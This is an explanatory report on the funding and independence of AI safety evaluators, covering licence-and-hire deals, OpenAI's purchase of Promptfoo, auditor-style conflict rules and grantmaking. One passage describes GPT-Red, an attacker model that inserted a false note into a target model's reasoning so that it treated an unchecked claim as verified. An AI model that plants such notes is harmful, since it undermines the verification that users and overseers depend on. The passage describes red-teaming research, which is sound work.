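Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia have all used licence-and-hire deals instead of buying a startup:

| Startup | Larger firm and date | Reported payment | Investors' reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million for the licence | Their money back |
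| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | 2.5 times their money |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | – |
| Enfabrica | Nvidia, September 2025 | Over $900 million, including pay for new staff | – |

None of these startups was a safety company. The payment figures come from press reports, and the returns for Inflection and Character.AI are estimates by the analyst Kenn So, whom Hutchinson cites. The figure for Amazon's licence fee comes from innovest's *The uncomfortable truths about reverse*. The fee alone would not have repaid the $414 million that Adept's investors had put in, so some of what they received presumably came from cash Adept had not yet spent.

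Licensed technology is often worth little to the larger firm without the people who built it. Google employees told the Wall Street Journal that they didn't know what the company would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

Staff the larger firm doesn't hire depend on how the startup divides the licence fee and on what remains of the business. *The Rise of Reverse Acquihires*, by the venture firm Founder Collective, counts about 300 people who moved to large technology companies through these deals in 2024 and 2025 and about 150 who stayed behind. Some of those left behind were paid later. Days after Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the AI coding company Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf and said that all remaining employees would share in the proceeds.

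#### Whether these deals damage the exit route

Siegel Singh argued in March 2026, for the Federation of American Scientists, that licence-and-hire deals could break the venture capital model, because they let the richest buyers get what they want without providing the very large exits that funds depend on. Talented people will also be less willing to join a startup if its founders may leave without them, and will choose safer jobs at the large firms. Fewer early employees will then make enough money to start their own companies, as former PayPal employees did in the 2000s.

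Investors in the best-documented deals got their money back or made a profit, often quickly. Inflection's earlier investors earned an estimated 25% a year and its later ones 14%, according to So. A fund that gets its money back early may be able to reinvest it, which makes a small profit more useful when it comes quickly.

Fast repayment helps a fund, but it does not make up for losing a large exit. In the worked example, the fund paid $4 million for its stake, expected $8 million from the chance of lasting success and needed $12 million in all. If the 30% chance of a sale became a 30% chance of a licence-and-hire deal, the deal would have to return at least 3.3 times the fund's money, which is more than even Character.AI's investors received.

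The answer changes if the deal saves a company that would otherwise have failed. If a third of the failures in the example became licence-and-hire deals that only returned investors' money, and ordinary sales stayed as likely, the fund's expected return would rise from 3.5 to 3.7 times its stake. Inflection and Adept were competing with far richer developers, so their investors might well have lost money without these deals. Siegel Singh's argument is stronger for startups that would have sold for a high price, but nobody can observe what Google would have paid to buy Character.AI outright.

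Hutchinson points out that the harm is also greater for later investors. They pay a price close to the company's peak value and need a bigger exit to profit. The newest investors in safety companies that raise money at valuations above $1 billion could be the ones who worry most about losing staff to a developer.

Investors can partly protect themselves through their contracts. Hutchinson suggests a right to veto licence-and-hire deals, or a clause that forces the startup to seek competing offers for the whole company when somebody proposes such a deal. Investors could also ask for a liquidation preference of twice their money, but that is still well below the 3.3 times in the example. Her most unusual suggestion is to let investors claim a share of the founders' future income, since the founders are what the buyer really wants.

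### How merger authorities have treated these deals

American authorities have looked into licence-and-hire deals but do not appear to have blocked or reversed any. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024. Hutchinson writes that both inquiries seem to have stalled after the change of president.

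The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, returned to the subject in January 2026, saying the agency would review whether companies were designing such deals "to try to escape Hart-Scott-Rodino review" (quoted by Consilium Law). The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires notice and a waiting period for large mergers. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) treats the remarks as a warning about deals that combine hiring with licences, access to data or other commercial agreements. Two months later, Siegel Singh mentioned an FTC investigation into the practice, but no public challenge to a deal seems to have followed.

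British and European authorities looked at the Inflection deal in 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring the team and licensing the technology together amounted to a merger, but cleared the deal because it didn't expect harm to competition. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the matter after national authorities withdrew their requests for a review. Hutchinson cites an August 2025 Reuters report in which a departing EU antitrust official said such deals faced scrutiny.

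Many safety companies are too small for their sale to require an American merger filing. The threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, and both reported valuations of Promptfoo were below that. The FTC can still investigate a smaller deal, but the buyer doesn't have to report it and wait for review before completing it.

The effect of stricter rules would depend on which deals they covered. If developers had to report licence-and-hire deals as they do mergers, these deals would lose their speed advantage and developers might buy more companies outright, which would usually be better for investors. *The new "exit," how policy choices led us here*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, attributes licence-and-hire deals partly to regulators' suspicion of ordinary acquisitions. If regulators made both kinds of deal difficult, a developer could still hire the people it wanted one at a time.

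### Hiring the staff one by one

A startup's investors receive nothing when a developer hires its staff in the ordinary way. Suppose a developer could buy an evaluation company for $100 million or hire its five best researchers for $3 million each, a total of $15 million. If it hires them, the company keeps its name, contracts and test software, but the next buyer will offer less for its shares.

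Developers sometimes choose a more expensive route because they want the technology, need the whole team at once or hope to avoid a dispute with investors. Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale but took only about ten employees, including Wang's closest colleagues. An evaluator usually has less to offer besides its staff. Developers can write their own tests, and a developer that hires an evaluator's researchers gets much of what they know about testing models.

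The risk that large AI developers will hire away key staff probably discourages investment in evaluators more than in companies that sell security products. A security firm with a thousand customers still has those customers after its chief scientist leaves.

### Buying a minority stake

A developer can also buy part of a company. A small stake gives the developer a closer view of the business and may lead to a larger deal. Nvidia invested in the chip-networking startup Enfabrica, then later licensed its technology and hired its chief executive without buying the company. An early investment by a developer is therefore not a reliable sign of an ordinary exit.

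A large stake can discourage other buyers. Because of Meta's stake in Scale, nobody can buy the whole company unless Meta agrees to sell, and a competing developer would probably not want Meta as its partner. In CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, which arranges sales of shares in private companies, said investors didn't understand what Scale's future exit would be. "Or did it kind of already have its exit?" he asked. The deal was largely an exit for existing shareholders, but anyone who bought shares afterwards needed another way to get their money back.

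The size of a developer's stake in a startup seems to matter a great deal to other customers and potential buyers. After Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, OpenAI still considered buying the company and later brought in its researchers to evaluate OpenAI's models. Meta's 49% stake in Scale worried Meta's competitors even though it carried no voting rights. These are only two cases, and the safe limit could be anywhere between them. A startup that wants several developers as customers has good reason to keep any one developer's stake small.

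### The net effect and how to measure it

OpenAI's purchase probably helped some AI testing startups and hurt others. Companies that sell simple tests to businesses using only OpenAI's models are most at risk, because OpenAI can include similar tests in its platform. Companies that test many developers' models, or monitor products in use, have a better chance of gaining customers, and a security firm might still buy them. The purchase probably changed little for evaluators of catastrophic risk, because a testing tool for OpenAI's business customers can't replace an outside evaluator.

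Investors were still funding AI security and testing companies after March 2026, including Alice and Rein Security. A general collapse in funding therefore seems unlikely, but these two rounds went to companies with established products or a focus on security. Any harm from the acquisitions would probably appear first among founders seeking initial funding for a simple testing tool.

The most useful data would be the number and size of seed rounds in AI testing before and after March 2026, with companies whose tools OpenAI's platform could replace counted separately from the rest. No such count seems to exist, and even a careful one might miss a moderate effect. If ten testing startups a quarter had been raising seed money, 30 would be expected to do so over the next three quarters, but chance alone could easily make that 24 or 36, so a fall of one-fifth would be hard to distinguish from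 chance.

Researchers would also need a comparison group. OpenAI's security breaches in the summer of 2026 gave businesses a new reason to worry about AI agents, so funding for testing might have risen that year even if the purchase held it back. Security companies that sell products OpenAI doesn't offer would make a reasonable comparison, since the breaches affected demand for those products too.

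Customer records would show sooner whether neutrality matters to customers. If Promptfoo's customers who use several developers' models cancelled more often after March than those who use only OpenAI's, it mattered to them. The neutral vendors could also ask new customers which tool they used before and why they left it.

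## The case against selling evaluators to the developers they test

Google wanted to leave Scale AI to protect its own research plans. People who object to developers buying evaluators have a broader worry, which is that a test result means less when the maker of the product owns the tester. Their argument has four steps:

1. Customers, regulators and the public usually can't check an AI system themselves, so they rely on somebody else's test.
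2. A good result reassures them because the tester had nothing to gain by missing a fault.
3. A tester that belongs to a developer has something to lose, because a bad result can cost its owner sales.
4. A good result then reassures people less, even if nobody has changed the test.

The blogger Brightmoor (2026), in *OpenAI Acquired the Auditor*, gives the example of a bank that has to satisfy a regulator and whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. Before OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026, the bank could report that an independent tool had found no serious weakness. After the sale, it could report only that a tool belonging to OpenAI had found none. Brightmoor accepts that the software may work exactly as before and that the people running it may be free from interference. The bank has still lost the claim to independence, which was part of its reason for using the tool.

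Customers' suspicion that an evaluator's owner hides flaws can do much of the damage, even if the owner hides nothing. Suppose one AI product in five has a serious flaw, and an honest test finds 90% of those flaws with no false alarms. A product that passes has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If customers think there is a 20% chance that the owner hides half of the flaws the test finds, they should instead estimate a 4.5% chance that a product that passes is flawed, which is nearly twice as high.

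### Softer findings before a sale

An evaluator that hopes to sell itself to a developer has a reason to test that developer less strictly. This incentive comes from the hope of a sale, so it would exist even if no developer ever bought an evaluator.

The prospect of a sale could give an evaluator's founders a stronger incentive to avoid criticising developers than fees do. Suppose the founders own 60% of the evaluator and expect a 30% chance that a developer will buy it for $100 million. Publishing a damaging report that cut that chance to 20% would cost them $6 million on average. Losing a customer who pays $1 million a year would cost them much less, since most of that money goes on staff and computing.

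The example assumes that developers prefer to buy lenient evaluators, which may be wrong. A developer that wants skilled testers would probably value a team that keeps finding serious faults in its models, provided the team reports them privately. It would be less pleased by a public report that alarms customers or delays a release. An evaluator hoping to be bought therefore has most reason to soften what it publishes, perhaps by wording a summary gently or leaving out a test the model would probably fail.

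The claim that AI evaluators soften their findings before a sale is based on their incentives. Brightmoor focuses on what happens after a sale and gives no example of an evaluator doing this.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire before making it one of its outside evaluators, so Goodfire's shareholders know that OpenAI might make another offer. But Goodfire also wants several developers as customers, which gives it a strong reason to protect its reputation. If it publishes a favourable report on an OpenAI model, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model was safe or Goodfire was generous.

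OpenAI also signed agreements with METR and Transluce, which are non-profits and have no shares for a developer to buy. If companies that OpenAI could buy consistently reached milder conclusions than these two about the same models, that would be a warning sign. But the evaluators have different assignments, so the comparison would work only where their questions overlap and they publish their answers.

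### What auditors and credit analysts can tell us

Companies pay the financial auditors who check their accounts for investors. TinyFish, which publishes commentary on AI agents, compares OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo with the conflicts of interest at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. More than half of the fees Enron paid Andersen were for work other than auditing. TinyFish argues that such incentives gradually change what a tester examines, even if no one acts in bad faith.

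Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. The act and the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, some of which are older, now keep the auditors of American listed companies at a distance from their clients. Similar rules for AI evaluators might look like this:

| Subject | Rule for auditors | Similar rule for evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the client | An auditor may not hold any | No shares in a developer it tests |
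| Shares in the auditor | An auditor is not independent if the client holds a direct stake in it or has agreed to buy one | No testing of a developer that invests in the evaluator or agrees to buy it |
| Other services | An auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audits | No testing of safeguards that the evaluator built |
| Fees | The fee may not depend on the result | No bonus for a good result |
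| Jobs | If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the audit firm generally cannot audit that client for a year | A waiting period when staff move to a developer |

These rules would be stricter than those AI evaluators usually follow. Under them, Goodfire could not act as an independent evaluator of Anthropic, because Anthropic has invested $1 million in it. The limit on other services might cause more trouble than the limit on ownership, because young companies often sell both tests and remedies. Haize Labs, for example, did red teaming and built safeguards with the same developers.

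Under auditing rules, an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client has to tell the audit firm and leave that audit. No matching rule covers an audit firm that merely hopes its client will buy it. Such a rule has probably never seemed necessary, because accountants hold most of the voting power in their firms and do not expect to sell them to clients.

Research on auditors who move to clients is inconclusive. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams reported in 2004 that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The former partners' influence over old colleagues may explain this, so the finding does not show that the partners were lenient before they left. In 2005, Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell reported no such pattern among companies that hired finance executives directly from their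 auditor.

Credit analysts are easier to study, because two agencies often rate the same company. In 2016, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia used these overlapping ratings to study analysts who left a rating agency to join a company they had rated. Before moving, these analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings relative to other agencies', but the researchers found no sign that they had done the same for other companies. Elisabeth Kempf later found that analysts who went on to work for investment banks had been more accurate overall than their colleagues.

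These results are compatible if analysts flatter a particular employer they hope to join but work harder when many employers might notice their skill. An evaluator of catastrophic risk is closer to the first case, which is more worrying, because the few developers that might buy it are the ones it tests. A security startup may have a dozen possible buyers and test the models of only a few, so a reputation for accuracy could raise its price. The comparison with analysts is imperfect because an analyst changes jobs alone, whereas an evaluator's staff and shareholders may disagree about a sale, and some could object to a softened report.

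### What a developer's own testers do better

A developer's employees can study a model throughout its training and change it when they find a fault. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models while they learned to resist. The models practised on tasks such as browsing the web, reading email and editing code, and both the attacker and the defending models improved over many rounds.

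GPT-Red discovered an attack that its creators had not seen before. AI models often write notes to themselves as they work through a problem, and GPT-Red inserted a false note that made the target model treat a false claim as already checked. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and called the result its most robust model so far. An outside evaluator could have found the same attack but could not have retrained the model.

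This is a good reason for developers to employ testers but a weaker one for them to buy outside evaluators, since OpenAI could build GPT-Red with its own researchers. Customers also have only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.6 is its most robust model, and an outside test would help them check that claim.

Ownership can also lead to more testing. TinyFish argues that most teams skip red teaming because it takes place outside the software they use to build products. If OpenAI makes it a standard part of Frontier, more teams will do it. Suppose 1,000 applications each have a serious flaw. If a fifth of their makers use an independent tool that finds 90% of flaws, they will find 180. If four-fifths use a built-in tool that finds only 60%, they will find 480.

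A business that wants to repair its chatbot is better off with a convenient test than with an independent one it never uses. Independence matters more when the business has to convince somebody else. The same software can serve both purposes, so a sale may help the engineers who use a tool while harming the regulators who read their reports.

Selling an evaluator to a developer worsens an existing conflict of interest. As some people reply, an evaluator already depends on a developer that pays it, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. But an evaluator with five equal customers loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, while an evaluator owned by a developer relies on that developer for its whole budget and needs its permission to publish. Companies also pay their auditors, but American law forbids them to own the firms that audit them.

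The argument for independence is much stronger for evaluators of catastrophic risk than for Promptfoo, because their readers are less able to check the results. Promptfoo's customers run the software themselves, choose the tests and can read every answer the model gave. If they doubt a result, they can try another tool on the same application. Readers of a report on catastrophic risk usually see only the conclusions. They cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model, and the evaluator may have to keep the details secret because they describe dangerous abilities.

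### Promptfoo under OpenAI

OpenAI has so far kept its main promises to users of Promptfoo's free version. In a notice dated 16 March 2026, a week after the announcement, Promptfoo said the company had joined OpenAI and would keep its open-source MIT licence. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists the same licence in November, a new release on 25 October and code changes on 9 November, the day of its check.

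The software also still tests competitors' models. Promptfoo's *Anthropic*, a guide to testing Anthropic's models, covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both released after the sale. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and lists both companies among its users.

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own service for testing applications, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, but customers can keep their Promptfoo tests with their own code and run them on their own computers, which makes it easier for them to leave OpenAI. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI planned to make existing Evals tests read-only on 31 October and shut the service down on 30 November.

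OpenAI instructs customers who move to rebuild their tests by hand and check any automated grader before relying on it, because scores may differ between the two systems. One customer, cboisen, could not find a button for exporting tests and asked other users in *Deprecation notice* where it was.

Closing Evals also increased OpenAI's influence over testing. OpenAI's customers could previously compare its service with an independent tool, but OpenAI now owns both the recommended tool and the models.

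AppSec Santa's *Promptfoo Alternatives* reports that very little changed in the short term for teams that run Promptfoo automatically, but that some want a tool that no model provider owns. It counted just over 17,000 users who had bookmarked the project on GitHub, and Agent Security Index counted almost 27,000 in November. Bookmarks are a poor measure of use, and OpenAI's recommendation probably accounts for some of the increase, but these figures don't suggest that developers have abandoned the project.

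#### Complaints about the grader and the owner

Promptfoo uses an AI model to judge whether an attack has succeeded. One of TinyFish's more specific objections is that the default judge was GPT-5, an OpenAI model. A judge might be more forgiving of answers that resemble its own. However, an OpenAI model was already the default at the time of the sale, so the new ownership did not cause this problem. Customers can also choose a different judge, and Promptfoo's instructions explain how to use an Anthropic model. Customers could grade the same answers with both models to see whether the results differ.

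TinyFish also complained that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform, so the same people might decide what goes into each. TinyFish doubted that an independent copy of the code could easily attract Promptfoo's 248 contributors or its large business customers.

Users can read Promptfoo's open code to see what its tests do, but they can't see which tests OpenAI's staff decided not to add. OpenAI could also influence comparisons between models by protecting its own against a newly discovered attack before adding that attack to Promptfoo, so that only competitors' models would fail. It could have done this with the attack that GPT-Red found. This could happen without bad intent, because companies normally fix their own products before publishing a weakness. Outsiders could check for it by comparing when new attacks appear in Promptfoo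 with when each developer's models become resistant to them.

OpenAI's good behaviour so far also serves its commercial interest. A free tool that works with every model brings developers into contact with OpenAI, and some of them may later pay for Frontier. OpenAI will find its promises harder to keep if a competitor starts using Promptfoo's results in its advertising. Eight months of releases are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond.

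Teams that want to avoid Promptfoo can use other free tools. Brightmoor suggests garak, from the chipmaker Nvidia, because it does not belong to a model provider. This is only partly reassuring, since Nvidia trains its own models and sells chips to most of the large developers. Microsoft and Tencent, which own two of the other tools on Agent Security Index's list, also train models. Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute, and AgentDojo, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, have no such connection, but AgentDojo is a research benchmark and neither directly replaces Promptfoo's red-teaming service.

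### What investors would lose if developers could not buy

Preventing developers from buying evaluators would protect independence, but it would also remove some of the richest buyers. The cost to investors depends on how much the remaining buyers would pay. In the worked example, the chance of a sale has to contribute at least $4 million of the $12 million that the fund needs:

| Chance of a sale | Sale price | Fund's expected return | Does it invest? |
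|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100 million | $14.0 million | Yes |
| 30% | $70 million | $12.2 million | Yes |
| 25% | $70 million | $11.5 million | No |
| 30% | $30 million | $9.8 million | No |
| 0% | – | $8.0 million | No |

The fund would still break even if the sale price fell by nearly a third, to about $67 million. But at $70 million, the chance of a sale can fall only slightly, to 28.6%, before the fund no longer breaks even. Excluding developers would probably reduce both the price and the chance of finding a buyer, so considering only the price underestimates the cost of the restriction.

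Extra business might offset some of the cost. If customers trusted an evaluator more because no developer could buy it, it would have a better chance of lasting success on its own. At a sale price of $30 million, the fund would invest if that chance rose from 10% to about 13%. If no sale were possible, the chance would have to reach 15%. These increases are plausible for a company whose customers care strongly about neutrality, but the only evidence that such customers will move their business is from the case of Scale AI, and most of it comes from Scale AI's competitors.

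#### Companies with enough other buyers

AI security startups could probably manage without developers as buyers. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 million for one, and two security firms would pay up to $90 million and $75 million. If the developer cannot bid, the first security firm still has to offer at least $75 million to outbid the second, and that is enough for the fund.

Security firms have good reasons to pay such prices. Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* explains that a bank that already buys from Cisco can add protection for its AI when it renews its contract, without approving a new supplier. SentinelOne bought the startup Prompt Security and is selling the startup's product to its own existing customers in the same way. The prices CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay for Dreadnode and Fiddler are each above the $67 million the fund needs, although the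 average sale price may well be lower.

Most security startups would lose few buyers if a restriction covered only the developers whose models they test. If it covered every firm that trains AI models, they would also lose Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services and security products and might want a testing tool for those businesses.

Evaluators of catastrophic risk would have far more trouble. Suppose two developers would pay $100 million and $90 million for such an evaluator, and the only other interested buyer values it at $40 million. If the evaluator is worth $20 million on its own and the two sides split the gain from a sale equally, the price without the developers is $30 million, which is too low for the fund to invest. Accounting and inspection firms could be buyers one day, since they already sell independent checks to large companies, but none has bought an AI testing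 company in any known sale.

Irregular may be an exception, because its tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks would interest security firms. But few of those firms could afford it at a price that would please its newest investors. The valuation it was seeking in September 2026 is about three times what CrowdStrike reportedly agreed to pay for Fiddler and Dreadnode together.

Interpretability companies depend heavily on developers too. The only large offer reported for Goodfire was one OpenAI was discussing. Drug companies might want its biology research, but they would have little use for a tool that monitors chatbots. Goodfire's investors could still hope for a stock market listing, which would suit a company worth more than $1 billion better than it would suit a small evaluator.

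A waiting period modelled on the auditing rules would cost investors less than a complete ban. Developers could buy an evaluator, but only if at least a year had passed since it last tested their models. A fund that wants 20% a year would treat $100 million received a year late as worth about $83 million today. Its expected return would be $13 million, so it would still invest, as long as the evaluator could survive for a year without the buyer's fees. The delay would reassure people who rely on the evaluator's latest reports, because a developer about to buy it could not have been its customer in the previous year. However, an evaluator could still hope for a sale and try to please a developer that might buy it later.

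## Grants, mission-driven investors and limits on ownership

An evaluator has little reason to please possible buyers if the people who finance it don't need a sale. Donors don't expect their money back. Some investors care enough about AI safety to accept a lower return or a longer wait. A company can also raise ordinary venture capital under rules that restrict who may buy it or how much its investors may earn.

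### How METR lives on donations

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for tests of whether AI systems can act on their own. METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund invests for profit, is also listed as a donor, so he apparently thinks some work needs donations as well as for-profit investment.

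METR's *Featured Research* says that METR "does not accept compensation" for assessing the risks of developers' models. However, developers give METR access to those models and large numbers of free tokens, the units by which they charge for use. A developer could raise METR's costs by withdrawing the tokens, or stop a test by withdrawing access. Donations remove the financial reason to please developers, but METR still has this practical reason to do so.

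METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI developers, including gifts that they direct others to make. METR's *Why donate?* links its independence to a wide range of donors. This refusal is expensive because those employees include some of the richest potential supporters of AI safety. Barnes, METR's founder, explained that judging developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with them on pay without being able to offer shares.

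### How much grantmakers can give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the dominant grantmaker in AI safety. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | Amount committed |
|---|---|
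| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion |

This growth weakens one argument for startups. The incubator organisers contrasted grantmakers' budgets with one AI lab's $180 million funding round, but Coefficient Giving committed nearly twice that in August 2026 alone. It approved $160 million, more than Goodfire raised in its February round, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The non-profit Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

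Grantmakers' time is now scarcer than their money. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, explains that they closed an open call for proposals to look for founders who could fill particular gaps. This may produce better organisations, but it makes funding harder to get for founders whose ideas don't fit those gaps.

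### The advice to try a non-profit first

Some advisers tell founders to start a non-profit and become a company only if that fails. They think grants distort research less than customers do, because grant funders usually want to improve the world too. More money helps little if it pays for work that doesn't make AI safer, and people in this field can easily believe they are helping when they are making things worse. Theoretical research can also be cheap enough to need no investors.

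The same advisers make an exception for expensive research. Only a handful of funders can pay for it, and if they dislike a founder, starting a company may be the only option.

Relying on a few funders can also make a charity's income very uneven. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and lived on its savings. The fall looks worse than it was, because a charity may record a multi-year grant as revenue in a single year, but Redwood still depended on a funder's next decision. The new grant, at about $35 million a year, is 12 times Redwood's 2024 spending.

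*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also describes Coordinal Research, whose founder asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and was turned down. He complained of six-month grant cycles in which he heard nothing, and wrote that there was "effectively one big funder". Large developers meanwhile released features similar to his safety tools. Faster grants might have helped him build the tools sooner, but neither they nor venture funding would have stopped the developers from offering similar features.

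Coefficient Giving has since become faster at approving grants, at least for some applicants. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated them. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute founded by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. He has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so an unknown founder may have to wait longer.

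#### Donors with ties to developers

Donors who don't need a sale may still have ties to the companies being tested. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant.

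SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices, has a similar conflict of interest. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has lowered its score three times, so the connection has not prevented criticism. But an auditor could not resolve such a conflict by pointing to a few critical reports, and readers can't tell whether SaferAI would have scored Anthropic lower if it had a different funder.

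### Donations that depend on developers' share prices

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, which could eventually bring far more charitable money into AI safety than Coefficient Giving spends today. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes where it would come from:

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable |
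| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | $95 | For many, not before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | $53 billion | $95 | Not settled |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 | Up to a year after the listing for most of it |

The founders' pledge is the least certain, because Anthropic calls it "voluntary" and "revocable" in its listing documents. The founders also pledged shares rather than a fixed sum, so the pledge's value depends on the share price. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it in October at the last private share price. At the listing price a month later, it was worth about 40% more.

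Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic has not said how its fund will choose recipients, and charities working on global health, poverty and animal welfare are also hoping for a share. Excluding the founders' pledge, the commitments were worth about $144 billion at the price of $87.64. Even 1% of that would be more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

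The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, is another possible source of grants. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants to reduce the risks of AI. It expects to spend over $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion on AI risks and medical research in the longer term. Zaremba says society needs independent institutions that evaluate models, among other things. As of early November 2026, however, none of the ten latest items on the foundation's news page announced grants for AI safety. An evaluator that refuses developers' money would also have to decide whether to refuse money from the foundation.

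Stan (2026) warns in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI developers is coming to depend on those developers' valuations. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

This dependence creates two problems. First, if AI share prices collapse, grants, developers' testing budgets and venture funding will probably all shrink together, so an evaluator that draws on all three is less secure than it looks. Second, it creates a conflict of interest. At Anthropic's November share price, a report that lowered the price by 1% would have cut the value of the charitable commitments by about $1.4 billion. A donor who has promised the shares to charity wouldn't lose that money personally, but might still hesitate to fund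 the report.

Donors can reduce both problems by selling the shares early and promising several years of grants from the cash. A fund that holds cash has no financial stake in the next test result. But shareholders can't sell until the sale restrictions end, and donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts many employees use, have no deadline for paying out what they receive.

### Investors who accept a lower return

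A mission-driven investor wants a return but chooses companies for their expected effect on AI safety, and so can finance companies that an ordinary fund would reject. In the worked example, an investor content to double their money would back the company even if nobody could buy it. An investor who only wanted to break even on average would back it at a 5% chance of lasting success, half the chance assumed in the example.

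These investors still need a way to get paid. A profitable company could pay dividends or buy back its shares, but a growing company usually wants to keep its cash. Wealthy individuals investing their own money can wait as long as they like, but most mission-driven venture funds have backers to repay. Those funds still need exits, though they may be more selective about the buyer.

Ralston's Safe AI Fund is openly commercial, and Ralston argues that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". The fund has invested in startups working on biological threats, identity verification and data centre security, all of which could sell to customers other than AI developers. Halcyon combines a grantmaking charity with a venture fund, so it can also support projects that have no commercial future.

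An investor's good intentions don't bind the next owner of the shares. A fund that reaches the end of its term may sell its stake to someone who cares only about financial return. If founders want later shareholders to be held to the same patience, they need to write it into the company's rules.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 on grants. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records $1,535,480 to start the organisation, and a later grant added $2,178,700. While it was a non-profit, Apollo also received some developers' money through the AI Safety Fund, which is run by an industry body of the large developers. That grant was for building tools that detect AI agents secretly pursuing their own aims. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo among 11 recipients that shared more than $5 million.

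In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving the charity that had hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also thought that safety research and tools needed to grow a lot to keep up with AI, and it expected safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

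Apollo set up a separate team to sell products, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents. It plans to sell first to the companies most advanced in building or using agents, and later to a broader market. Selling software is a more familiar business to investors than evaluating catastrophic risk. A cybersecurity firm with no interest in testing unreleased models might well want to buy a tool for monitoring agents.

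The new products also create a conflict of interest that the non-profit didn't have. If OpenAI bought Apollo's monitoring software, Apollo could end up judging its own product when it assessed OpenAI's safeguards. Rules like those for auditors would forbid this.

#### The money and the intellectual property

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the Safe AI Fund, the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson and several others. Apollo didn't announce the amount, but said that investors had offered more than it wanted and that they understood and supported its mission. Philanthropic donors will continue to fund Apollo's governance work and part of its research.

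Apollo had to buy the non-profit's intellectual property, because a charity generally can't give valuable assets to private owners. It hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the non-profit that amount. The non-profit's donors had received no shares for their grants, so this payment was the only compensation the charitable side received for work that investors might now profit from.

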